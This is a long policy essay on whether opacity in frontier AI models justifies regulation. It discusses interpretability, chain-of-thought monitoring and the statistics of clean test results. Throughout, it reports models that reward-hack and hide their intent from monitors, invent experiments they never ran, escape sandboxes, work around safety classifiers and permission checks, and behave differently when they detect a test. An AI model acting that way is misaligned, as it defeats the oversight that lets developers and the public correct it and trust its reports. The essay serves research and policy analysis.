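# Regulating AI developers when their systems are opaque, and whether that requires evidence of harm

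## Opacity and the kinds of rule in dispute

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that can write text and software, analyse data and operate other programs across many subjects. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train the most capable models. Policy writers call these companies frontier developers, and laws usually identify them by the computing power they use. No frontier developer can fully explain why its models behave as they do. Some people think this alone justifies legal duties on the companies, while others think lawmakers should wait for evidence that the models cause harm or act against their makers' intentions.

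### How developers make a model

A conventional program consists of instructions that a programmer wrote. If a bank's software refuses a loan because the applicant earns too little, someone else can find that rule in the code. Developers of AI models instead begin with a network of simple processing units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by another number, called a weight, and adds up the results. It then applies a fixed, simple function f to the total and passes the result on. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ puts out f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ).

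An untrained network produces nonsense, and developers train it by changing its weights until it no longer does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. The developer runs examples through the network, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Throughout this process, no one writes down the rules by which the finished model will work.

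The developer ends up with a file that contains every weight, and can reproduce the model's calculations from it by arithmetic alone, but the file does not explain what the numbers stand for. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes two obstacles to understanding such a model. A model may be opaque in practice, because it has more weights and connections than a person could inspect and because its developer may replace it before a full review could finish. It may also be opaque in principle, meaning that no human, including the developer, is in a position to understand it. Because training rather than a programmer determined part of how the system works, nobody may be able to say which elements came from human choices and which from patterns in the data. "In principle" is slightly strong, since Wood and Rebera use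 it even where people merely do not know the relevant mathematics yet, and research could in time shrink that category.

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model that answered immediately said "sugar cube" and defended the choice, while a model with a chain of thought considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle in writing before choosing correctly. The chain of thought is further output from the same weights, so researchers have to check separately whether it matches the computation behind the answer, even though it is easy to read and tempting to treat as an explanation of the model.

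An agent is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools such as a web browser, a memory and the ability to run code. Opacity matters more in agents because fewer people can check an output before it takes effect. Wood and Rebera imagine an image-recognition system that flags an unarmed person as a threat, for reasons its users could not have foreseen. A guard reviewing the footage would catch the mistake, but a system that controls a weapon might act on it. Models also often comply more readily with harmful requests as agents than as chatbots, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

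### Three things that go by the name of opacity

People use the word "opacity" for at least three different situations. Jenna Burrell distinguished them in a 2016 paper on machine-learning algorithms, and *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a philosophy blog post about her paper, describes each one and a remedy for it.

Some systems are opaque because their owners keep the workings secret. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a program that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed its use in *State v. Loomis*, the court could not verify the method because it was a trade secret. The court let judges keep consulting COMPAS, with written warnings and not as the deciding factor. Yet COMPAS is a fairly ordinary statistical model, and Rost argues that any reviewer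 with statistical training could assess it if given access. Mandatory disclosure would solve most of the problem. Where publication would let people game a system, the owner can disclose its workings to an auditor instead.

In other cases the information is available, but most people cannot understand it. The typical borrower would learn very little from the published source code of a credit-scoring program. Teaching helps here, as do specialist journalists who can explain the information, but more disclosure does not. The US congressman Ro Khanna made a similar point in September 2026 when he compared AI leaders to a priesthood speaking Latin, as The Tribune reported in *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). He added that the matter behind the jargon is "pretty straightforward". That may be true of the policy questions he was discussing, but the models themselves are not straightforward.

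There is also much about a frontier model that nobody knows, including its developer. Rost observes that full access to the weights and training logs does not solve this problem. A court that ordered a developer to hand over everything would receive an enormous file of numbers with no explanation of them, because none exists. The blog post identifies one solution, redesigning systems so that they do not rely on mechanisms people cannot interpret, but acknowledges that this is difficult now that systems relying on such mechanisms are in use. The alternatives are to find the explanation through research or to govern the model without one.

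Opacity here means what nobody can explain, and corporate secrecy means that a company has information outsiders lack. Frontier developers present both problems. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and test most advanced models, particularly those used only internally. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses the term "strategic opacity" for withholding details of model architecture and training data on grounds of intellectual property. A legislator can make an ordinary case for a law requiring disclosure of those details without claiming that neural networks are impossible to explain. A company cannot answer a request for its test results by saying that nobody understands the model.

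### Process rules and substantive rules

The laws in dispute also differ in kind. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes process regulation, which limits how developers work, from substantive regulation, which limits what they can do with their systems. In the paper's food example, a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule because the manufacturer can keep the same recipe as long as it reports the contents. An ingredient ban is a substantive rule because the recipe has to change. For AI, process rules include duties to register a model with the government, assess its risks, document security measures and report incidents. A ban on deploying certain models in certain ways would be substantive.

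Substantive rules require more knowledge from a regulator than process rules do. An agency needs some reason to think an ingredient is harmful before banning it, but it can require a label without having formed a view. Casper and colleagues base their argument on this difference. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. However, they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because documentation and reporting produce the missing knowledge.

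Food labels are a less encouraging precedent than they first appear. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) follows US nutrition labelling from 1973, when the Food and Drug Administration proposed a standard format, and describes a system that delegated much of the work to private companies and left people without an effective remedy for inaccurate labels. Without someone to check compliance, a process rule produces mostly paperwork. The categories can also overlap. A duty to test a model is a process rule, but if a regulator may block the model's release based on the results, the law limits both how the developer works and what it can do.

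### Rogue behaviour, misuse and error

People who want evidence before regulation need to say what it should be evidence of. Rogue behaviour is action by an AI system that no human directed and that clearly goes against the intentions of its developer and user. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, uses a narrower concept, the "rogue deployment", which its *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. A single agent that deletes files against instructions shows rogue behaviour but is not a rogue deployment.

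Misuse is different because a person supplies the harmful aim. Subimal Bhattacharjee, a policy adviser writing in the Hindustan Times in September 2026, cites examples from Anthropic's own account of how people abused its model Claude: one user sought help making the chikungunya virus more harmful, and a group with ties to Iran used the model to choose which US warships to strike. In ordinary error, such as inventing a fact or writing faulty code, the model attempts its assigned task and fails. The July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by agents running on an OpenAI model is the leading candidate for rogue behaviour, strictly defined.

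Real cases are not always easy to classify. Bhattacharjee also recounts that a setup error at Anthropic left supposedly sealed test systems open to the internet, and that three copies of Claude then broke into real companies during safety drills. Anthropic found the break-ins only after reviewing 141,006 test runs. People made the first mistake, and at least one model seems to have treated a real firm as part of the exercise. Whether that counts as rogue depends on what the model had been told to attack and what signs it had that the target was real. Classification also matters to the argument over evidence. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that incidents involving misuse and user safety are increasing, which is a reason for concern about AI but does not establish that models act against their makers.

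### The two positions

The case for acting now begins with Wood and Rebera's point that people cannot predict opaque systems as reliably as other systems, and that ruling out particular behaviours is harder and perhaps impossible. On this view, a developer that chooses to build and sell a system it cannot explain should have to investigate it, document what it finds and guard against what it cannot foresee. A clean record is limited reassurance, because nobody knows why the system has behaved well so far or whether it will continue to.

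The case for waiting begins with the damage a mistaken law could do. Casper and colleagues, who argue against waiting, quote several versions of this case. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, saying that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science. The investor Martin Casado wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, most of them academics, asked that risks meet a high standard of evidence before governments pursue "highly committal" policy.

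These camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors apply their condition to highly committal policy, leaving room for lighter duties, while Casper and colleagues grant that ignorance can count against substantive rules. The hard disagreement is over laws that would delay or stop a model when nobody can show whether it is dangerous or safe. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma," in which early action may be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave societies exposed.

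### The exchange of autumn 2026

By 2026 some of the most prominent calls for regulation came from the companies that would be regulated. In June Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay about how slowly political institutions move compared with AI. He asked for mandatory testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios expected the proposals to revive the accusation that Anthropic favours strict rules because they would lock in its dominance. In July thousands of people at AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to get involved in regulation, Financial Express reported in *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026).

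On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within the decade. Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development. He proposed that outside evaluators work within the companies with the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that they coordinate with China on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call, though Altman's post sought government help chiefly with international coordination.

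President Trump replied on Monday, September 14, in posts quoted by ABC News in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He called the idea of "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" "a HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to a news agency report in Mint, he also used the word "hoax" for the executives' calls for federal regulation. He said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. The suspicion behind that question is hard to reconcile with the one Axios described, since the same rules are unlikely both to ruin Anthropic and to entrench it.

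Trump's quoted posts did not address whether anyone can explain the models. Two days later, his outside technology adviser, David Sacks, offered more of a legal position. He said developers should be responsible for the safety of their products and would be "liable" if problems arose, so new regulation was unnecessary. Neither party fully agreed with its leaders. The Week, in *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), noted that the Republican governors of Florida and Utah were pursuing state rules despite the president, and that some progressives doubted the warnings of doom that most Democrats took seriously.

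The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, followed later in September. Amodei also wanted legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for it on November 30. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) listed the proposals. Mandatory risk assessments and resident evaluators are process rules. Government power to block unsafe models, the proposed safety thresholds, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor are substantive rules. Amodei still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar replied the same evening that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to do it.

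## What can be learned about a model from inside and from outside

To tell a safe model from a dangerous one, a regulator depends on the existing methods for studying models. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal calculations. Others read its chain of thought or use behavioural testing, which means judging the model by its outputs alone. Developers combine these methods before releasing a model and publish many of the results in a document called a system card.

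### Examining the internal calculations

A model processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. At every token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called an activation. A developer can record these lists exactly but can't interpret them by reading one number at a time, because a neuron usually responds to several unrelated things and a concept is usually represented by a pattern across many neurons.

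Researchers who already know what they are looking for can use a linear probe. For example, to find out whether a model's activations differ between tests and real use, they collect transcripts of both and record an activation a for each. They then look for a list of weights w and a constant b that make w·a + b positive for tests and negative for real use, where w·a is the same kind of weighted sum that a neuron computes. Finally, they try the formula on new transcripts. Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2025, and their probes could distinguish the two kinds, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026).

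A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers strengthen or weaken the pattern in the activations while the model is running and see whether the output changes. Abdelnabi and Salem did this in 2025 with patterns that track whether a prompt looks like a test, and it changed how readily the model complied with harmful requests.

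A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. For a wider search, researchers train a second network to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training pushes most of the f values to zero, so only a handful of patterns account for any one activation. Researchers call these patterns features. They label a feature by collecting the passages where it is strongest and looking for what those passages share, so a label such as "Texas" is an educated guess.

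The next step is to trace how features affect one another. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The trace showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for the idea of a capital to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step without writing it down.

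The researchers reported that this method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in these cases, they traced a simplified stand-in for the network that captured only part of its computation. A person needed hours to follow the computation on a prompt of a few dozen words, while an agent's working session can run to many thousands.

By 2026 developers were using more automated tools in their checks before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a "natural language autoencoder", a tool that puts the model's activation at one token into words. Anthropic gave the tool to an automated investigator, a version of Claude, which searched transcripts for places where these descriptions differed from what the model had written. Claude then grouped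 the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version won decisively in trial runs the model said it had done, although it could not run code in that session. The tool described the activations at that passage as an invented account of an experiment. In another transcript, a simulated user had become heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model handled this well, declining to make major life decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. The tool repeatedly described the conversation as a scored exercise, although nothing in it mentioned grading. In other cases, the activations suggested that the model had settled on a harmful action before it wrote any reasoning about whether to take it. Anthropic did not consider any of these patterns a sign of significant misalignment.

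The descriptions need checking because the tool that writes them is another trained network and could produce a plausible but wrong description. The browser game offers an independent check, since the model could not have run the trials it reported. No similar evidence confirms the reading of the emotional-support conversation. The sample was also narrow, since Anthropic ran the analysis on transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. Anthropic gave examples of patterns but did not estimate how much of the model's behaviour they explain.

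Evidence from inside a model can distinguish cases that look identical from outside. When a model makes a false report about a test, it may be making an honest error, or its activations may represent the report as false while it writes it. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that its activations represented those actions as transgressive at the time. Such a finding helps show whether an incident was an error or rogue behaviour, but an outside auditor who can only send prompts to the model cannot make it.

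Interpretability research has also found causes of model behavior that would be hard to guess from outputs. *Overview*, a third-party summary of the April 2026 card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal patterns associated with positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act more impulsively, while patterns associated with negative emotions made it more cautious.

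In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and bet that the field would have something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Interpretability tools have improved greatly since then and now contribute to safety assessments of Anthropic's most capable models. The goal still looks distant, however. Reaching it would mean finding most problems that nobody had flagged, and using a tool to explain transcripts that another method has already flagged is diagnosis rather than detection.

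### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought is far easier to work with than activations because it is ordinary text. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) reported that reasoning models often stated outright that they intended to cheat, in phrases such as "Let's hack". The cheating was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, such as tampering with a program's tests instead of making the program work. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini as it worked on coding tasks. They found that this could be much more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. GPT-4o was weaker than o3-mini, which is encouraging for efforts to supervise systems more capable than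 the supervisor.

A developer that finds such statements will be tempted to penalise them in training. OpenAI tried this and found that most of the misbehaviour continued, while the model learned to hide its intent. This is probably because a model can avoid the penalty by leaving the incriminating words out of its reasoning, which is easier than doing the task properly. OpenAI advised developers not to apply strong training pressure to the chain of thought.

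Google later ran into the same problem by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's accompanying safety report. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the model used hacking-related terms, fell by 61% during training, while features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

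An overseer who judged progress by searching the reasoning for talk of hacking would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown. Monitoring was still of some use, because the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. In a comparable Google run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, the amount of hacking-related talk stayed roughly constant, which makes the penalty the most likely cause. But the effect comes from a small run that did not feed into any production model, so its size may not carry over to larger runs.

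Google told this story to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, Google's safety report calls chain-of-thought monitoring one of its most effective techniques and says that Google avoids using the monitors' results as a training signal. Other developers have had trouble keeping monitoring separate from training. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers how much its models' reasoning was exposed to grading pressure, which thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* sums up as "quite a lot".

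Even without such a penalty, the written reasoning may leave out important parts of how a model reached its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That description came from text about arithmetic in its training data and was a reasonable account of how people add.

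A harder test is whether a model can do something harmful while a monitor reads its reasoning. SHADE-Arena is a set of 24 tasks in which researchers instruct an agent to complete a long piece of ordinary work and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Anthropic searched for the instructions that produced the most successful concealment. Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected about 25% of the time when the monitor could not see its reasoning, and 16–17% of the time when it could. Seeing the reasoning helped less than one might hope because the model wrote very little of it, even when Anthropic allowed the maximum, and did about as well with written reasoning turned off. The researchers told the model to hide what it was doing, so the results measure ability and are little evidence of how often the model would try.

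Developers have also begun to measure how well a model can control the content of its reasoning when instructed to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best at this of the models it had tested, and took the result as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark for measuring this control did not yet exist.

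The chain of thought can still be informative despite these results. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that their team at Google DeepMind helped move the field away from the belief that written reasoning is often unfaithful. A model can add two small numbers without writing anything, but it may need to write out its plan for a long and difficult operation, and people can then read that plan. Consistent with this, thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when motivated to, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. The protection from monitoring therefore depends on which tasks are hard for a model, and fewer tasks are hard as models improve.

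It also depends on developers continuing to build models that reason in words, which some experimental designs do not. In Coconut, which researchers at Meta and their collaborators described in December 2024, the model feeds its latest activation back into the network as the next input without first turning it into a word, so several steps of reasoning leave no text. A developer that switched to such a design would give up much of the record that monitors now read. Gemini 4 Argon and Mythos 5.1 both still write readable reasoning, but Anthropic measured slightly more illegible and unfaithful reasoning in Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Opus 5, and its April 2026 card for Mythos Preview devoted a section to ruling out coded content. The record also has to be intact, and altered transcripts in the Hugging Face incident put that in doubt.

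### What a clean test result establishes

Behavioural testing requires no theory of how a model works. A tester gives the model many tasks and counts the failures. For an opaque system, these counts are often the most direct evidence available. If there are no failures, the tester can use simple arithmetic to work out the most that the result can establish.

Suppose that a model fails with some unknown probability p each time it runs, that the runs are independent of one another, and that the test cases are typical of real use. The probability of seeing no failures in n runs is then

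(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were large, a clean record would be a remarkable coincidence. By convention, statisticians often draw the line at 5% and reject any value of p that would produce a clean record less often than that. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of the condition gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

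After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. A model that people use a million times a day could therefore fail 300 times a day and still be consistent with the result. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, a tester would need about three million runs without a failure. The true rate might be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the test cannot distinguish these possibilities. Whether 300 failures a day would matter depends on their severity, which could range from a clumsy sentence to a deleted database.

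The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's published check for whether Mythos 5.1 was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on tests of dangerous abilities. A grading model scored 500 transcripts from biological and chemical tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and rated none above 1 out of 10 for signs of sandbagging. With no positive cases, the upper bounds on the rate of sandbagging are about 0.6% and 1%. These bounds cover only sandbagging that the grading model could have detected from the text. For the biological and chemical tests, Anthropic also used a version of the model without the usual safety training, which might behave differently from the version on sale.

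Rare events therefore tend to appear only once a model is in use. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of the new model and found cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with permission checks turned off. These made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. An event with a 0.01% chance of occurring in each test run has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 independent runs.

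Independent test runs are also hard to achieve. If a tester runs 100 scenarios 100 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, the repeats add no information. 10,000 runs without a failure then provide only as much evidence as 100, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% instead of 0.03%. Real tests fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 included about 4,100 investigations, but they came from about 2,100 starting instructions, each tried by two investigator models.

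The remaining assumption, that the tests resemble real use, is the hardest to satisfy. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of situations with several agents, both increasingly common uses of these systems. During outside testing of Fable 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside it. The partner then looked back and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had used the same flaw. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity, but it is troubling that the earlier model's behaviour had gone unnoticed.

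Tests that do find failures give a more direct estimate. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan uses to measure reward hacking across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each scored 4.1%, and several other developers' models were above 10%. Gray Swan points out that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities. With only 25 scenarios, though, the ranking is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

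### Models that can tell they are being tested

This arithmetic assumes that a model behaves the same way during a test as it would in use. That assumption is undermined by evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, because the model may then behave differently. More tests of the same kind cannot solve this problem. Car makers have exploited a similar weakness by programming engines to run cleanly when the software detected an emissions test. Training can produce such a difference in an AI model without anyone programming it.

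Models can clearly tell tests from real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked frontier models to classify transcripts as one or the other, and the models did much better than chance. *Overview* reports that in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026), drawing on the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports on training in coding environments where gaming the grader was a high risk. About 24% of episodes there carried hidden signs that the model registered being graded, and it almost never said so. In these cases, registering this affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself.

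Newer models seem to have more of this awareness. Thezvi describes it as much higher in Gemini 4 Argon. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced the suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, may be part of the reason. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 work in which mentions of being tested rose sharply during training aimed only at making the model more capable.

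For the 5.2 release, Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The fall could reflect a large improvement in safety, but some of it could come from better recognition of the test, since Mythos 5.2 was also among the models most suspicious of being tested. The outputs alone cannot show how much. Anthropic says that the higher suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

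The rule of three can be extended to allow for this. Let r be the share of test runs that a model recognises as tests, and suppose, as the worst case, that it never fails in those. Only the other runs, a share of 1 − r, then carry any information about real use, and the bound becomes approximately

3 / (n(1 − r))

If the model recognises 30% of tests, 10,000 clean runs allow for up to about 430 failures in a million daily uses, instead of 300. That increase is tolerable, but at 99% recognition the figure is about 30,000, and if the model recognises every test, a clean record places no limit on failures in use. To calculate the limit, a tester would have to know the share of tests the model recognises, which no one can measure just by counting how often a model says it is being tested.

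The worst case may be far from the truth, since recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does, and the evidence on whether it does conflicts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* review much the same experiments. Schoen and colleagues inserted statements about being tested into models' reasoning, or removed them, and found that models took covert actions less often when they reasoned that they were in a test. Aranguri and Bloom found that several models tended to behave more safely when they voiced awareness of being tested, and that this awareness made one of them, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff ran similar experiments on open-weight models and found at most small effects.

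Differences between the models and the tasks might account for the conflict. This kind of experiment also can't rule out that a model recognizes a test without saying so. Deleting a sentence about testing from the chain of thought doesn't remove the activations that produced it, so the model could still behave as if it were being tested. This is a realistic concern, given what Deckenbach and colleagues found. They trained models on invented documents describing how developers design evaluations, and the models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks even when they never mentioned being tested. The small effects that Knecht and colleagues found are therefore good evidence about spoken awareness in the models they studied, but weaker evidence about test recognition in general.

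A model can also behave worse when it detects a test. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them flawed in ways that rewarded cheating. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated readily on graded tasks but still refused ordinary requests to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It complied with such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and placed a visible grader in its environment. A test could therefore overstate the danger this model poses to ordinary users, although tests of other models could err in the opposite direction.

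One way to investigate whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to examine its internal activations. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, by Yalvaçer, describes how Anthropic did this. Researchers look in the activations for signs that the model has recognised a test, suppress them, and repeat the test. If the model then behaves worse, its original score was probably too favourable. If its behaviour doesn't change, either recognition made no difference or the researchers suppressed only part of it, and they need a way to tell which.

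Researchers are trying to check methods for detecting whether a model recognises a test by building models in which they know the answer beforehand. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to leave a recognisable marker when a prompt looks like a test, without mentioning testing in its reasoning. It recognises tests from their prompts nearly as well as the model it was made from. Researchers can therefore check whether a detection method finds this recognition when they know it is present. Passing this check does not guarantee that a method will work on a frontier model whose awareness arose unplanned in training, but a method that fails it is not ready for use in deciding whether a model is safe to release.

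## Why not understanding a system might justify a legal duty

Even with the best available methods, a developer knows its own model only in part. The argument from opacity starts from this gap and ends in a legal obligation. Its supporters rarely set it out in steps, but most of them rely on some version of four premises:

1. The developer cannot reliably predict what its system will do in conditions unlike those it has tested.
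2. If the system causes harm, much of the harm will fall on people who did not agree to the risk.
3. The developer is better placed than anyone else to learn more about the system.
4. Without a legal duty, the developer has weak reasons to do so, or to tell others what it finds.

These claims are factual, so they establish a duty only when combined with a moral principle. The usual principle is that anyone who profits from exposing others to a poorly understood risk owes them an effort to understand it.

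### How well the premises hold up

The claim about prediction has good support. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei makes the same point as Wood and Rebera. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example. xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made a series of antisemitic remarks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, tried rewording the instructions and then complained that the problem lay deeper in the model.

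A system with a long record of success can still fail in unfamiliar conditions. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee, describes programs for the board game Go rated more than 1,000 points above the best human. Russell's research group at Berkeley found that an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would not have troubled a human opponent. The difficulty is limited to unfamiliar conditions, however, since developers can predict everyday behaviour well enough for other businesses to build products on it.

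An earlier version of the claim about consent appeared in 1985, when the lawyer Peter Huber coined the term "public risk" for threats that are mass-produced, widely distributed and largely outside the understanding and control of the people who bear them. He and his contemporaries were mostly thinking of nuclear power, pollution and manufactured goods. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) extended the idea to AI. A customer who lets an agent read her email has accepted some risk, but Hugging Face had not accepted any when OpenAI's test agents attacked it.

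An activity is not wrong just because people did not consent to it, since pedestrians never agreed to cars. Sam Altman made roughly this point in October 2026 when he told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the benefits of AI. A Los Angeles Times columnist quoted him in *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) and asked whether people like Altman should strike that balance. This is a fair reply, because a company that keeps the profits and shares the risk will tend to accept more risk than the public would.

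Asma Shora, a visiting fellow at Cambridge, argued in the Hindustan Times that AI companies can learn more about their models than outsiders can, because only the companies hold the models and the records needed to understand them. OpenAI's outside investigators struggled to get the full dataset on the Hugging Face attack and could not query the model involved. But much of this advantage comes from corporate secrecy, which a law could reduce by giving outsiders access. Shora's argument therefore supports requiring developers to admit other researchers at least as well as it supports requiring them to do all the research themselves.

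Competition weakens a developer's motive to investigate its own systems. Julie Guirado of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, wrote in Persuasion (2026) that each company reasons that a rival will build whatever it does not. Spending commitments add to the pressure. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, published in Common Dreams before Anthropic listed its shares, reported that the company had committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over a decade and could not cancel about 80% of it. A finding that delayed a product would be very expensive for a company with those commitments.

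Companies can also withhold unfavorable information. Khan, in *Slippery slop*, recalled that Meta set up its own oversight initiatives from around 2018, and that jury trials later revealed it was concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admitted in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as a concession that a long disclosure can still be incomplete.

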